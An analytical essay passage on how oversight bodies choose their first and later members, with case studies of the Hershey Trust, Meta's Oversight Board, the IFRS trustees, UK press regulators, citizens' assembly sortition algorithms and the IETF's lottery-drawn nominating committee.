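In most of these Danish cases, nobody outside the board has much power over it. Pennsylvania's Hershey Trust is different, because the state attorney general supervises charitable trusts and can take the trustees to court. Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created the trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans, and in 1918 he gave it his stock in his chocolate company. The trustees elect their own successors and control the Hershey Company with roughly 80% of its votes.

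This arrangement provided continuity but did not always do much for the children. At the start of 2005, the school had no more pupils than in 1963, although the trust's assets had grown to billions of dollars. More than half of those assets were in Hershey stock, so the school's finances depended heavily on one company.

The trustees tried to change that in 2002 by selling their controlling stake. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the day the plan became public. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. But he was running for governor, and he went to court to stop the sale because it might eliminate local jobs. He argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", a theory that Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* condemns as turning trust law upside down. After he won a preliminary injunction,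 the trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65.00.

Hansmann and Thomsen warn against judging foundation ownership by this one episode, since Hershey outperformed both its industry and the wider stock market over the surrounding four years. That record also makes it harder to conclude that the trustees had been running the company badly and that Fisher then stopped the remedy. It is safer to conclude only that an outside enforcer brings its own interests. Fisher had voters in central Pennsylvania, while the pupils came from across the country and had no vote on either him or the trustees.

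The office also had trouble enforcing ordinary good conduct. It reached a settlement on self-dealing in 2003 and another on board pay in 2013, but critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016) said that questionable spending continued after both. Further allegations of extravagance, self-dealing and disregard for term limits led to a third agreement in July 2016. FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016) carries the official summary, which includes these terms:

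- Trustees may serve no more than ten years, with an extension of up to one year in exceptional circumstances.
- Five named trustees must leave by the end of 2017.
- Ordinary pay for a trust company director is $110,000 a year, adjusted for the cost of living.
- The board must give the attorney general 30 days' notice before electing anyone, with a résumé that discloses any relationship to sitting members.

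The notice rule is the most useful of these for other founders. It gives an outsider time to object to a candidate but leaves the choice to the board. But the agreement did not end self-selection. The board was to grow from ten members to thirteen, and according to Fortune (2016), it had nine seats to fill after the forced departures and another resignation. The remaining trustees of a troubled board would therefore help choose most of the new board.

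When her office announced the deal, the enforcer, Attorney General Kathleen Kane, was herself under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* reports that she was later convicted and resigned. A founder should probably not leave enforcement to a single officeholder.

The trust also has close ties to the company it controls. Hershey Trust Company's *Board of Directors* lists Maria Kraus as its chair since 2024 and as chair of the Hershey Company since 2025. This can make sense for an owner that wants to influence a business and collect dividends. An oversight body should forbid its chair from also leading the organization it oversees, because the chair would have to judge decisions he or she had helped make.

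### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that an independent body would hear appeals about which posts Facebook (now Meta) removed or left up. There was no accepted outside authority to appoint its members. Under the charter published in September 2019, the company chose the co-chairs, and together they chose the other members. The four co-chairs included a former Danish prime minister and a former American federal judge. The company announced the first twenty members, including the co-chairs, in May 2020.

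After this founding stage, selection passed largely to the board. A committee of members picks candidates, and both Meta and the public may suggest names. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees of a separate trust formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their decisions about content.

The trust also pays the board. Facebook put in $130 million in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it has already given, so it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting that year's budget. But when the money runs out, the board depends on Meta for more. Facebook also chose the first trustees, so appointments to both the board and the trust trace back to the company. Charter amendments need the agreement of Meta, the board and the trustees, so Meta cannot rewrite the charter alone, but the board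 also cannot widen its own powers without Meta.

The members have shown independence from the company. In May 2021 they upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty its rules did not provide for, and told it to decide again. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board publicly criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but could not reverse them, because its rulings bind Meta only on particular posts and accounts and its advice on general policy is not binding.

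That was still the board's position in early 2026, when it took up its first case about a permanently disabled account. The board is a working appeals body whose members can embarrass Meta, which founded it, but Meta decides how much of the business they can control and whether to keep funding them. Letting members choose their successors removed one source of company influence, and the limits on the board's powers and money probably matter more now.

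### Whether such members answer to anyone

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call self-appointed guardians of a company's mission "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". They mean the directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the bodies that oversee the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics usually worry that such people will give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians, and no reward depends on the mission's success, the guardians can harm both the investors and the mission.

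They see much less danger at the Hershey Trust, because its trustees have a duty to raise money for the school, and that mostly suits the other shareholders too. The objection is therefore more serious for oversight bodies, which exist for cases where the company's interests conflict with the public's. So the Danish and Hershey records offer little reassurance about how self-selected overseers would use power against the company.

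If investors could dismiss the overseers, the overseers would answer to people who profit from weak oversight. Defenders of self-selection can reply that members may be answerable to others without being elected. Buchanan and Keohane think accountability needs standards, information and someone able to penalise failure. A charter can set the standards, and members can provide the information by publishing their reasons, votes and conflicts of interest. Finding someone able to penalise failure is harder. Governments can penalise ICRP by ceasing to follow its advice, but a company's users and neighbours usually have no similar way to punish its overseers.

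The members also cannot be relied on to police one another. Philea (2026), a European association of foundations, describes a model law that requires at least three board members so that they can oversee each other. That is better than a single trustee, but colleagues who owe one another their seats may be slow to complain, and members of a board that has drifted to 5 to 0 may not see a problem. Many countries also have outside supervision, although IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies.

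So the reply works fairly well for a body that only advises, as long as it publishes its reasons. A body that can bind a company also needs an outside enforcer with limited powers. The enforcer could reject a candidate with a conflict of interest, fill a seat that the members leave empty too long, make the body publish its reasons, and remove a member for misconduct. It should not be able to overturn a decision just because it disagrees, or it becomes the real overseer, as Fisher briefly did at Hershey. The founder should also give more than one party the right to complain to the enforcer. In the Howard Hughes case, only the attorney general could sue, and if he had chosen not to, the executive committee might have kept control of the charity.

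## Using an outside nominating committee

Sitting members can choose their successors, but someone else must choose the first members. A founder who should not do this alone can set up a nominating committee. Established organisations also use such committees to fill ordinary vacancies, but a committee has more influence at a founding because there are no sitting members to object to a poor choice.

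### From the convener to the first members

The convener first decides how to choose the committee's members. It can pick individuals, or it can name offices, such as the president of a national academy, and accept whoever holds them. Naming offices makes it harder to pick people it expects to be friendly. The convener can also leave the choice to chance or to other groups. The engineers who write internet standards draw their committee's voting members by lot, and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, takes delegates from its constituencies.

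Next, the convener or the committee publishes the criteria, which cover the skills the body needs, the time a member must give, the ties that rule a candidate out and any balance between regions or professions. An open call helps reach people nobody on the committee knows, while busy people who would never apply are approached directly. The committee then checks candidates for conflicts of interest, interviews a shortlist and chooses its nominees.

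The committee may appoint the oversight body's members or only propose them. If it only proposes them and the convener can reject any number of names, the convener can keep rejecting them until it gets a list it prefers. A reasonable compromise is to let the convener reject one name per seat, with published reasons, after which the committee's second choice takes office. Where the law requires a company's directors to make the appointments, the company can bind itself in advance to accept the committee's names.

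Most founding committees should then dissolve. A standing committee can fill later vacancies, which avoids the drift that comes when a body picks its own members, but the company being overseen can lobby it indefinitely. International regulators chose a standing committee for the board that oversees how auditing and ethics standards for accountants are set. According to Investment Executive's *PIOB nominating committee welcomes European Commission to its membership*, the committee consisted of the World Bank and three international groups of financial supervisors before the Commission joined.

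An outside committee moves the problem back only one step, because the convener still has to choose the selectors and, if it knows them well, may be able to guess whom they will pick. A committee helps most when its members have a public office or reputation that they do not owe to the convener and could damage by choosing badly. It also helps if they have a single task and no later role, since selectors who cannot expect a seat, a contract or another term have less reason to please the convener. But once the committee has dissolved, nobody has to answer for a bad choice.

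### Seven people choose nineteen trustees

The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) used this method when it restructured in 2000. National accountancy bodies had founded it in 1973 to write accounting rules that companies could use across borders. Its board met a few times a year, with more than 70 people attending, most of them part-time volunteers with other employers. By the late 1990s, the IASC wanted regulators to accept its standards for companies that listed their shares abroad. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mattered most because it controlled access to the largest capital market. *Calls Heard for More Independent IASC*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reported that the American standard-setter pressed for an independent decision-making body with an independent overseer.

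The overseers were to be trustees, who would appoint the standard-setters and raise money but stay out of technical decisions. An IASC working party published the first plan in December 1998, and it called for twelve trustees. The International Federation of Accountants would appoint three, and other international organisations another three. A nominating committee would choose the remaining six, but it would be only formally separate from the old board, because its members would be IASC's advisory council, its recent chairmen and the federation's recent presidents. The accounting profession would therefore have had a hand in filling nine of the twelve seats.

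IASC received more than 85 letters about the plan. European respondents mostly wanted a large standard-setting board that represented many countries, while the Americans wanted a small, expert and independent one. In the compromise of November 1999, the experts got the standard-setting board and geographical balance moved up to the trustees. The following month the old board appointed a new nominating committee with seven members, whom IAS Plus' *Members of the Nominating Committee (2000)* lists:

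- Arthur Levitt, chairman of the SEC, who chaired the committee
- Howard Davies, chairman of the UK Financial Services Authority
- Michel Prada, chairman of the French securities regulator
- Andrew Sheng, chairman of the Hong Kong securities regulator
- James Wolfensohn, president of the World Bank
- Karl Baumann, chairman of the supervisory board of Siemens and deputy chairman of the German accounting standards board
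- James Copeland, chief executive of the accounting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu

The nominating committee's members chose their own chair, Levitt, according to Ruder, Canfield and Hollister's *Creation of World Wide Accounting Standards* (2005). Five of the seven members held public offices that IASC had not given them. Four of those five ran securities regulators, so they could also help get the new standards accepted.

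The committee had to fill 19 trustee seats under two sets of rules. The regional rules required six trustees from North America, six from Europe, four from Asia and the Pacific, and three from anywhere, as long as the overall regional balance was kept. The professional rules let the accountants' federation nominate five trustees (IASC Foundation, 2003). Three more seats went to a preparer of accounts, a user of accounts and an academic, each chosen after consulting international organisations for that group, and the other eleven were open. The federation was guaranteed 26% of the seats, almost the same as the 25% in the first plan, but its former presidents no longer helped to choose the other trustees.

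The committee announced its choice of trustees on 22 May 2000, with Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as their chair. Two days later the national accountancy bodies approved the new constitution and the trustees took office. The accountancy bodies therefore knew whom they were giving power to. Volcker told Congress in *Statement of Paul A. Volcker* (2001) that the old board had agreed to "effectively vote itself out of existence".

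It had a strong reason to do so, because its standards would have been worth much less without American acceptance. A company that already sells its products everywhere has no comparable reason to give way. The founding also broke Rousseau's rule that the drafter should hold no office. David Ruder, a former SEC chairman, and David Tweedie, Britain's chief accounting standard-setter, had served on the working party that designed the new structure. Ruder became a trustee, and the trustees unanimously chose Tweedie to lead the new standard-setting board. Both were well qualified, but their appointments make it harder to tell whether the structure was designed to suit the public or the people who designed it.

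The trustees filled the other standard-setting seats more openly, by advertising and considering over 200 applicants. Their funding was less independent, because the organisation cost about $16 million a year and much of this came from large companies that would have to follow the standards and from the five biggest accounting firms, which would use the standards in their audits.

### Why public authorities got a say in 2009

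After the nominating committee dissolved, the trustees chose their own colleagues and successors. Trustees served three-year terms, renewable once, and could amend the constitution by a 75% vote. No outsider could formally veto a new trustee, though the accountants kept their right to nominate candidates for five seats.

That became harder to defend as governments turned the standards into law. The European Union required its listed companies to use them from 2005. American companies still used American rules, yet North Americans held six of the nineteen trustee seats. European banks and accounting bodies complained that too few trustees came from countries using the standards. In February 2005, while the European Commission was pressing for changes, the trustees replaced an American colleague with a European, as Jopson (2005) reported in the Financial Times. The Commission had held no seat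 on the committee of seven, although it could do more than almost anyone to help or hinder the standards.

Later that year the trustees asked eight senior public officials, including the heads of the World Bank and the European Central Bank, to help them find candidates. This group, described in IAS Plus' *Advisory group on IASCF trustee selection* (2005), could only advise. By 2008 more than 100 countries required or permitted the standards or had set dates for adopting them. In the IASC Foundation's *Proposals and Issues for the Constitution Review* (2008), the trustees acknowledged that the standard-setting board was "a private sector body de facto setting law in many jurisdictions", yet had no direct link to any government. American authorities also wanted public accountability before they would go further towards adopting the standards.

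The trustees therefore created a Monitoring Board in January 2009. Its first members were the European Commission, the SEC, Japan's financial regulator and two committees of the international association of securities regulators, with the Basel Committee of banking supervisors as an observer. The trustees still find and nominate candidates, but the Monitoring Board must approve every appointment and reappointment. It must apply published criteria and decide by consensus.

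In effect, the regulators whose standing had supported the first appointments gained a permanent role in approving appointments. Their one-time support was enough to start an advisory standard-setter, but it was no longer enough once the standards became binding on thousands of companies.

Véron (2011), an economist who studied the foundation for many years, agreed that the trustees had been "essentially self-appointed" and that this was unsatisfactory, but he thought the remedy, the Monitoring Board, was faulty too. The standards are mainly meant to serve investors, and public authorities with many other concerns could not be relied on to speak for them. The board also controlled the trustees without belonging to the foundation, which he called "backseat driving". Because it acted by consensus, one member could block an appointment. He wanted either to bring the board inside the foundation,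 with at least as many investors as officials, or to end its veto and have officials and investors each publish an opinion on every candidate.

The second option seems more useful to other founders, because published opinions would embarrass trustees who picked a weak candidate but wouldn't let any government leave a seat empty. But the foundation kept the veto. It widened access in smaller ways. The constitution it published after changing its name (IFRS Foundation, 2018) provides for 22 trustees, including one from Africa, and allows people to nominate themselves for advertised vacancies.

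### Two foundings after the Leveson inquiry

Britain tried to keep both the government and the newspaper industry out of appointing a press oversight body, and the industry responded by founding its own. In 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl. The government asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the conduct of the press. His report of November 2012 proposed that newspapers set up a new, independent regulator and that a separate body check whether it met certain standards. Neither the government nor the publishers were suited to making the appointments, because ministers should not control the people who judge newspapers and publishers had dominated the previous complaints body.

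The main political parties agreed on a Royal Charter, a founding document that the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter, which took effect in October 2013, created the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press regulator deserves official recognition and does not handle complaints about newspapers. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who checks that ministers fill public posts fairly, appointed a committee that chose the panel's board. The charter barred ministers, members of parliament, publishers and editors from sitting on that board. In April 2014 a minister told the House of Lords that the appointments were not the government's business (Parallel Parliament, *Press Regulation Debate*, 2014).

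The committee chose a barrister, David Wolfe, as chair in June 2014, and five more members started that November, according to Inforrm's *Royal Charter Press Recognition Panel to begin on 3 November 2014* (2014). When the panel recruits new members, it must ask the Commissioner to confirm in writing that the process was fair, open and based on merit. The Commissioner has delegated this check to the head of the Civil Service Commission. In that position, Owen (2024) dealt with a request about two new members. Her role was limited to examining the process, and she did not choose the members.

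Publishers were not reassured. Their trade association, quoted in InPublishing's *The 'Yes, Minister' Recognition Panel*, argued that the charter depended on the executive power of the state, that politicians and campaigners had written it without the press, and that ministers had imposed it. The Commissioner also held office on ministers' recommendation, so the chain of appointment did lead back to the government. But he had a separate public role, and no minister could choose a panel member. The association therefore had a stronger case against the charter than against the appointments.

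Most of the industry backed its own regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which had a longer chain of appointments. An industry group led by Paul Vickers of the newspaper publisher Trinity Mirror drafted the rules and appointed a "foundation group", according to the campaigners Hacked Off in *Hacked Off response to the appointment of Sir Alan Moses* (Inforrm, 2014). A retired senior judge, Lord Phillips, chaired this group, which included a columnist from *The Sun* and another from *The Guardian*. The group picked a five-person appointments panel led by a retired civil servant, Sir Hayden Phillips. The panel's two industry members were the editor of *The Times* and a former editor of the *Manchester Evening News* (Ponsford, 2014, *Witherow and Horrocks represent industry on five-strong IPSO appointments panel*).

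The panel first chose Sir Alan Moses, an appeal court judge, as IPSO's chair. He then joined the panel to choose the rest of the board. Seven of the twelve board members came from outside the press, and the panel had to consider publishers' views when it filled the five industry seats. The board then chose the complaints committee, after hearing from publishers through the company that collects their fees. Outsiders had a majority at several stages, but the publishers had started the appointment process, written the rules and kept control of the money.

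Most national and regional newspapers joined IPSO, while *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed outside and handled complaints themselves. Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, rejected IPSO as a body run for the press. IPSO has never applied to the Press Recognition Panel for recognition, but a smaller regulator, Impress, did and was recognised in October 2016. By the early 2020s Impress had about a hundred member publishers, mostly small local, specialist or online ones, and no national newspaper. Much of its money came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, and this funding gave larger publishers another reason to keep away.

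The carefully appointed panel therefore had one small regulator to oversee, while the body that publishers had helped to choose covered most of the press. Publishers would probably have refused a differently chosen panel as well, because they objected to any regulator that needed approval under a charter written by politicians.

Parliament also passed a law in 2013 to make refusal expensive. It would have let courts order a publisher outside a recognised regulator to pay the other side's legal costs even when the publisher won. Ministers never brought that rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Without it, a publisher gained little by joining Impress.

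### Signs that the committee is not working

A committee of distinguished people may still be drawn too heavily from one circle. Volcker had run the investment firm James D. Wolfensohn Inc. for eight years, as CFO noted, and the firm's founder sat on the committee that chose him. Deloitte's chief executive was also on the committee, and one of the trustees was Deloitte's co-chairman. At IPSO, *The Sun* and *The Times* supplied members at two successive stages, and both papers had the same owner as the *News of the World*.

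None of these links proves favouritism. Few people have run a central bank, and Volcker was an obvious candidate. But the accounting committee had no member from an investors' organisation, so its members were unlikely to suggest anyone whom regulators and executives did not know. A founder can check for such links by comparing the selectors' past and present employers with those of the people they choose. One match means little, but if most of the chosen members have worked with a selector, the committee should have searched more widely.

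Secret criteria are easier to spot, because the committee announces names without explaining how it judged them. Hacked Off called the creation of IPSO "breathtakingly opaque", but that criticism fits the earlier stages better, since IPSO's appointments panel did advertise for directors.

Published criteria can also be too rigid. The accounting foundation required every standard-setter to show a high level of technical knowledge of accounting, but Véron observed that it had recently chosen a chairman, Hans Hoogervorst, with limited accounting experience. Véron did not object to the choice and blamed the rigidity of the criteria. It is better to publish only a few criteria, so that the committee can follow all of them. The committee can also publish the number of applicants and its reasons for each appointment without naming the people it turned down.

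A convener's veto may influence nominations even if it is never used. If the committee knows that the company can refuse any name, it may leave out candidates who seem likely to cause trouble, and outsiders will see only a smooth process. The veto's influence is easier to see when it leads to repeated rejections or long vacancies. Requiring the committee to consult the company is less dangerous, provided that the company's comments are public and the committee can ignore them.

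The committee also needs scrutiny after the founding. IPSO's appointments panel continued to operate, and IPSO's chair sits on it except when it is choosing a new chair, according to InPublishing's *IPSO announces Appointments Panel*. IPSO says the panel also appointed Sir Joseph Pilling to review IPSO's independence. Pilling was an experienced outside reviewer, but the panel that selects a board should not also select the person who judges whether that board is independent.

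If the organisations to be overseen may refuse to take part, the founder should find out whether they will before the committee starts work. A company can sign a binding agreement to open its files and respond to the body's findings before it knows who the members will be. If it will agree only after seeing the names, it has a veto over the appointments, even if the rules give it none. If it will not sign, a better committee is unlikely to help, and the founder needs a law or a major customer that makes staying outside worse for the company than joining.

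## Drawing members or selectors by lot

A convener who picks the selectors may be able to guess whom they will choose. Drawing lots makes their choice much harder to guess, although somebody still has to decide whose names go into the draw. The convener can draw the overseers directly, as organisers of citizens' assemblies draw their members, or draw only the selectors and let them find suitable overseers. Drawing selectors is less familiar, but it suits a body that needs technical skill.

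### From the invitation to the final panel

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who meet for several days, hear evidence and make recommendations on a public question. Nobody has to serve, so the organisers send thousands of invitations to random addresses and then choose from the people who accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5% of those invited accept. At a 3% acceptance rate, organisers need to send 10,000 letters to get 300 volunteers.

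Organisers of a national assembly in Germany have to choose a limited number of towns before sending the letters, because municipalities keep their own address registers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for choosing the towns and deciding how many letters each one gets, and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition.

People who accept an invitation to serve differ from those who don't. Graduates, for instance, tend to accept more often. Organisers correct for this by setting quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and drawing the final panel at random within them.

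Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of four, and eight of them are graduates. Half the population has a degree, so the quota is two graduates and two non-graduates. Both non-graduates are certain of a seat, while each graduate has a 25% chance. Without the quota, everyone would have a 40% chance, but the average panel would have 3.2 graduates. The organisers therefore cannot have both a representative panel and equal chances for every volunteer.

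### Raising the lowest chance

Treating the eight graduates alike is easy with one quota. Real assemblies often have quotas on four to eight features, and even finding one panel that meets them all can be a hard computing problem. Older programs added members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection.

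The method that Flanigan and colleagues developed, Leximin, controls those chances directly:

1. Start with a few panels that meet every quota.
2. Work out how often to use each panel so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible. Then raise the second-lowest chance as far as possible, and so on.
3. Search for another valid panel that would improve the result. If there is one, add it and repeat the second step.
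4. When no further panel would help, draw one of the panels using the chances from the second step.

Fairness depends only on each person's overall chance of being selected, and a relatively small set of panels is always enough to produce the best possible chances. The program therefore doesn't need to list every possible panel, which would take far too long.

Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with an older program, Legacy, on data from ten real assemblies run by six organisations. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance of selection would have been 6.4%. Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance Leximin gave anyone was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than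 anyone had under Leximin.

Legacy rarely selected people with several over-represented features at once. Such people could not have made up for this by volunteering more often, because the typical gap in selection chances was too large. Someone whose chance in the final draw is 100 times lower than average would have to volunteer 100 times as often as average, which is impossible when average response rates are 2 to 5%.

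This is strong evidence that Leximin treats volunteers more equally, but not that fairer panels make better decisions. Leximin also doesn't help the 95% or more who ignored the letter.

An organiser can also let the public watch the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels included them.

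### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers usually report their own features, so they can lie. If one of the eight graduates in the small example claims to have no degree, there seem to be three non-graduates for two seats. The liar's chance of being selected rises from 25% to 67%, and the two real non-graduates are no longer certain to get seats.

The quota creates that temptation, but Leximin can add to it when there are many quotas, because it raises low chances of selection without limiting how high others become. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a rule called Goldilocks that tries to keep every chance from being too low or too high. A founder should also check what the people drawn have said about themselves before they take their seats, since a company might encourage friendly volunteers to claim whatever traits the panel lacks.

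*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. An organiser could do this by drawing a panel at random, discarding it if it breaks a quota, and repeating until one passes. With real quotas this would take far too long, so the paper gives a faster algorithm with the same result.

The methods differ once the quotas leave some room. Suppose the panel of four may have either one or two non-graduates:

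| Rule | Chance for each non-graduate | Chance for each graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two non-graduates | 100% | 25% |
| One or two, using Leximin | 50% | 37.5% |
| One or two, every valid panel equally likely | 60% | 35% |

Leximin always picks exactly one non-graduate here, because that gives graduates, who are the least likely to be selected, their best chance. The uniform draw sometimes picks two, which makes individuals' chances slightly less equal, but its rule is easier to explain to a suspicious public. In either case, whoever writes the quotas has more influence over the panel than whoever picks the algorithm, so the founder should publish the quotas before anyone volunteers.

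### How internet engineers draw their selectors

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership and so no obvious electorate. In 1992 its architecture board, which had largely chosen its own members, backed a replacement for the internet's addressing scheme that many engineers opposed. The engineers revolted, then gave the choice of leaders to a nominating committee with ten voting members drawn by lot. They have drawn a new committee every year since 1993.

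Volunteers must show that they belong to the community. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, sets out three ways to qualify:

- They attended at least three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online.
- They chaired a working group, or served as its secretary, in the past three years.
- They were a listed author or editor of at least two IETF documents in the past five years.

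Most of the other rules are in Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. Sitting leaders and the organisation's employees may not volunteer. No more than two voting members may have the same primary employer. The president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, appoints a chair, who runs the process but does not vote on candidates. The leadership bodies send non-voting liaisons. The previous year's chair stays on as an adviser and is the only person who can ask for the current chair's removal.

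The committee invites nominations, consults the community and chooses one candidate for each open post. Its members cannot be candidates that year, so they cannot choose themselves.

Another body then confirms each choice. The architecture board reviews candidates for the steering group, which manages the standards work, and the Internet Society's trustees review candidates for the architecture board. A body that rejects someone is supposed to explain why to the committee, which must pick another person. The rules don't limit the number of rejections, and the discussions are confidential. But when a post falls vacant mid-term, a candidate counts as confirmed if the reviewing body doesn't reject them within two weeks. Iceland's constitutional draft had no such protection if its ratifier failed to act.

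### A draw that anyone can check

For the first three nominations committees of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a member of the clergy drew names from a container. In 1996 the chair's spouse drew them. The IETF then switched to a calculation. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes it in enough detail for anyone to repeat.

The chair first publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names several upcoming public lotteries. After the draws, the chair puts the winning numbers into a fixed order and runs them through a hash function, which turns a text into a large and effectively unpredictable number. The chair divides this by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one is the first member's position on the list. To find the second member, the chair changes a counter attached to the text, hashes it again and divides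 by the number of people left.

In July 2026, the IETF drew names for its nominating committee (NomCom) from 168 volunteers, using the numbers from four lotteries. The first hash left a remainder of 20, so the 21st person on the list, Luis Contreras of Telefónica, was drawn first. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the lottery numbers, hashes and results, and allows a period for challenges.

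If the chair could change the list after seeing the lottery results, adding one name could change every later choice. Eastlake therefore advises freezing the list before the lotteries and skipping anyone who turns out to be ineligible instead of deleting them. In 2025, after some participants objected to the timing of the lotteries, the chair moved all of them to after the deadline for challenging the list (Overeinder, 2025, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*). The last lottery should also contribute a lot of randomness, because otherwise someone with a little influence over it could work out which result to aim for.

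Other organisations can easily copy the procedure. RIPE, a forum for internet network operators centred on Europe, used public lottery numbers to draw its own nominating committee in December 2024.

### Why the limit per employer matters

A fair draw can still produce a lopsided committee. If 30% of a large pool works for one company, drawing ten people with no limit per company gives that company three or more seats about 62% of the time and a majority (six or more) about 5% of the time. The limit of two seats per company prevents both results, as long as volunteers report their employers honestly.

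The actual pools are less concentrated, but the limit still has an effect. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, 30 of whom gave Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, as their employer. Without the limit, Huawei would have had about a 19% chance of getting three or more seats. In 2026, four of the first ten names drawn came from Huawei. The chair kept the first two, skipped the other two and continued down the list until ten places were full. Nothing suggests Huawei did anything wrong, since a large company with many engineers in the IETF will have many volunteers.

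Duke calculated that, with 300 legitimate volunteers and no per-company limit, an attacker attempting a takeover would need 365 people in the pool for an even chance of a majority. With the limit, no single company can win a majority. Three companies acting together could fill six seats, but they would need a combined 771 volunteers for an even chance of doing so. So many newcomers would be hard to miss, particularly because qualifying through attendance takes at least eight months.

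The limit can be evaded. The IETF doesn't routinely check employers, and a company could pay consultants who list themselves as independent. Online attendance has also made it cheaper for one person to register under several names. A founder who uses this method to choose a company's overseers should probably also ask about recent employers, major clients and shareholdings, and exclude anyone with a substantial tie to that company. Two members out of ten with ties to the same company may be tolerable when the pool includes many rival companies, but there is less reason to allow any when the body oversees only one.

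### How East Belgium started its citizens' council

The IETF could draw on an existing community with attendance records, but a founder who wants experienced people on a new kind of body may have nobody to draw from yet. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of just under 80,000 people, had this problem when its parliament voted in February 2019 to create a permanent citizens' council.

Parliament had already tried a citizens' dialogue on childcare, and the results encouraged several parties to look for a permanent version (Foundation for Future Generations, 2019). Under the new system, a council of 24 chooses topics and convenes a separate citizens' assembly on each. Carnegie UK explains that the council's members are drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly, so that they know how the process works. But the first council had to meet before any assembly had been held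 under the new law.

Parliament temporarily filled the gap with twelve members drawn by lot from the population, six from the childcare dialogue and one from each of the six parties in parliament. According to Chwalisz (2019), *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, the council started work on 16 September 2019, and its first members were to leave in stages. Former assembly members replaced them, so the parties lost their seats without a vote to remove them.

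This is a useful model for a first appointment because the exception ended automatically. Its weakness is that the convener's own politicians held a quarter of the seats when the council chose its first topic. They could not outvote the other members, but experienced politicians can have disproportionate influence over newcomers. A company that copied the model should not reserve seats for its own people.

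Residents sent in close to thirty suggestions after the first call for topics. The council's first three assemblies covered health care, inclusive education and affordable housing, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Parliament doesn't have to adopt an assembly's recommendations, but it must discuss them with the assembly's members and give reasons for rejecting any. The council then checks what happened to the recommendations.

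### Can people chosen by lot do the job?

Defenders of citizens' assemblies often answer doubts about expertise by pointing to how much members learn. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes a typical process of five to thirty meeting days, in which members study prepared material and then question experts, interest groups and affected people. That much preparation seems enough for many questions about what the public should accept. Irish assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion before the referendums that legalised them, and those questions depended largely on moral judgment.

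Drawing members by lot works less well for a body that has to find faults in a company's records. Experts can teach members how an audit works, but members with no background may not notice what the company has left out. It makes more sense to draw the selectors by lot, since they only have to recognise competent people, with outside help if they need it. The founder can also restrict the pool to people with relevant experience, as the IETF does. This raises the average skill of those drawn, but a founder that writes the entry rules can use them to keep out its critics.

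Staff can also steer members who know little about the subject. newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), an early outline of East Belgium's system, had one full-time official run the draw, prepare information and list experts. That official could influence an assembly considerably without breaking any rule. In the working system, the assembly chooses which experts to hear and can ask for more information, according to Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because members can only request experts they have heard of. It would help if one organisation ran the draw, another prepared the briefings, and neither answered to the company.

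Turnover is a disadvantage if members leave just as they begin to understand the organisation, while its lawyers and managers stay. East Belgium keeps some experience by drawing its council from former assembly members, and the IETF does so by retaining the previous chair. But turnover also makes capture harder, because a company has little time to befriend a member who will soon leave and cannot seek another term. The disadvantage is even smaller for selectors drawn by lot, because they have only one task.

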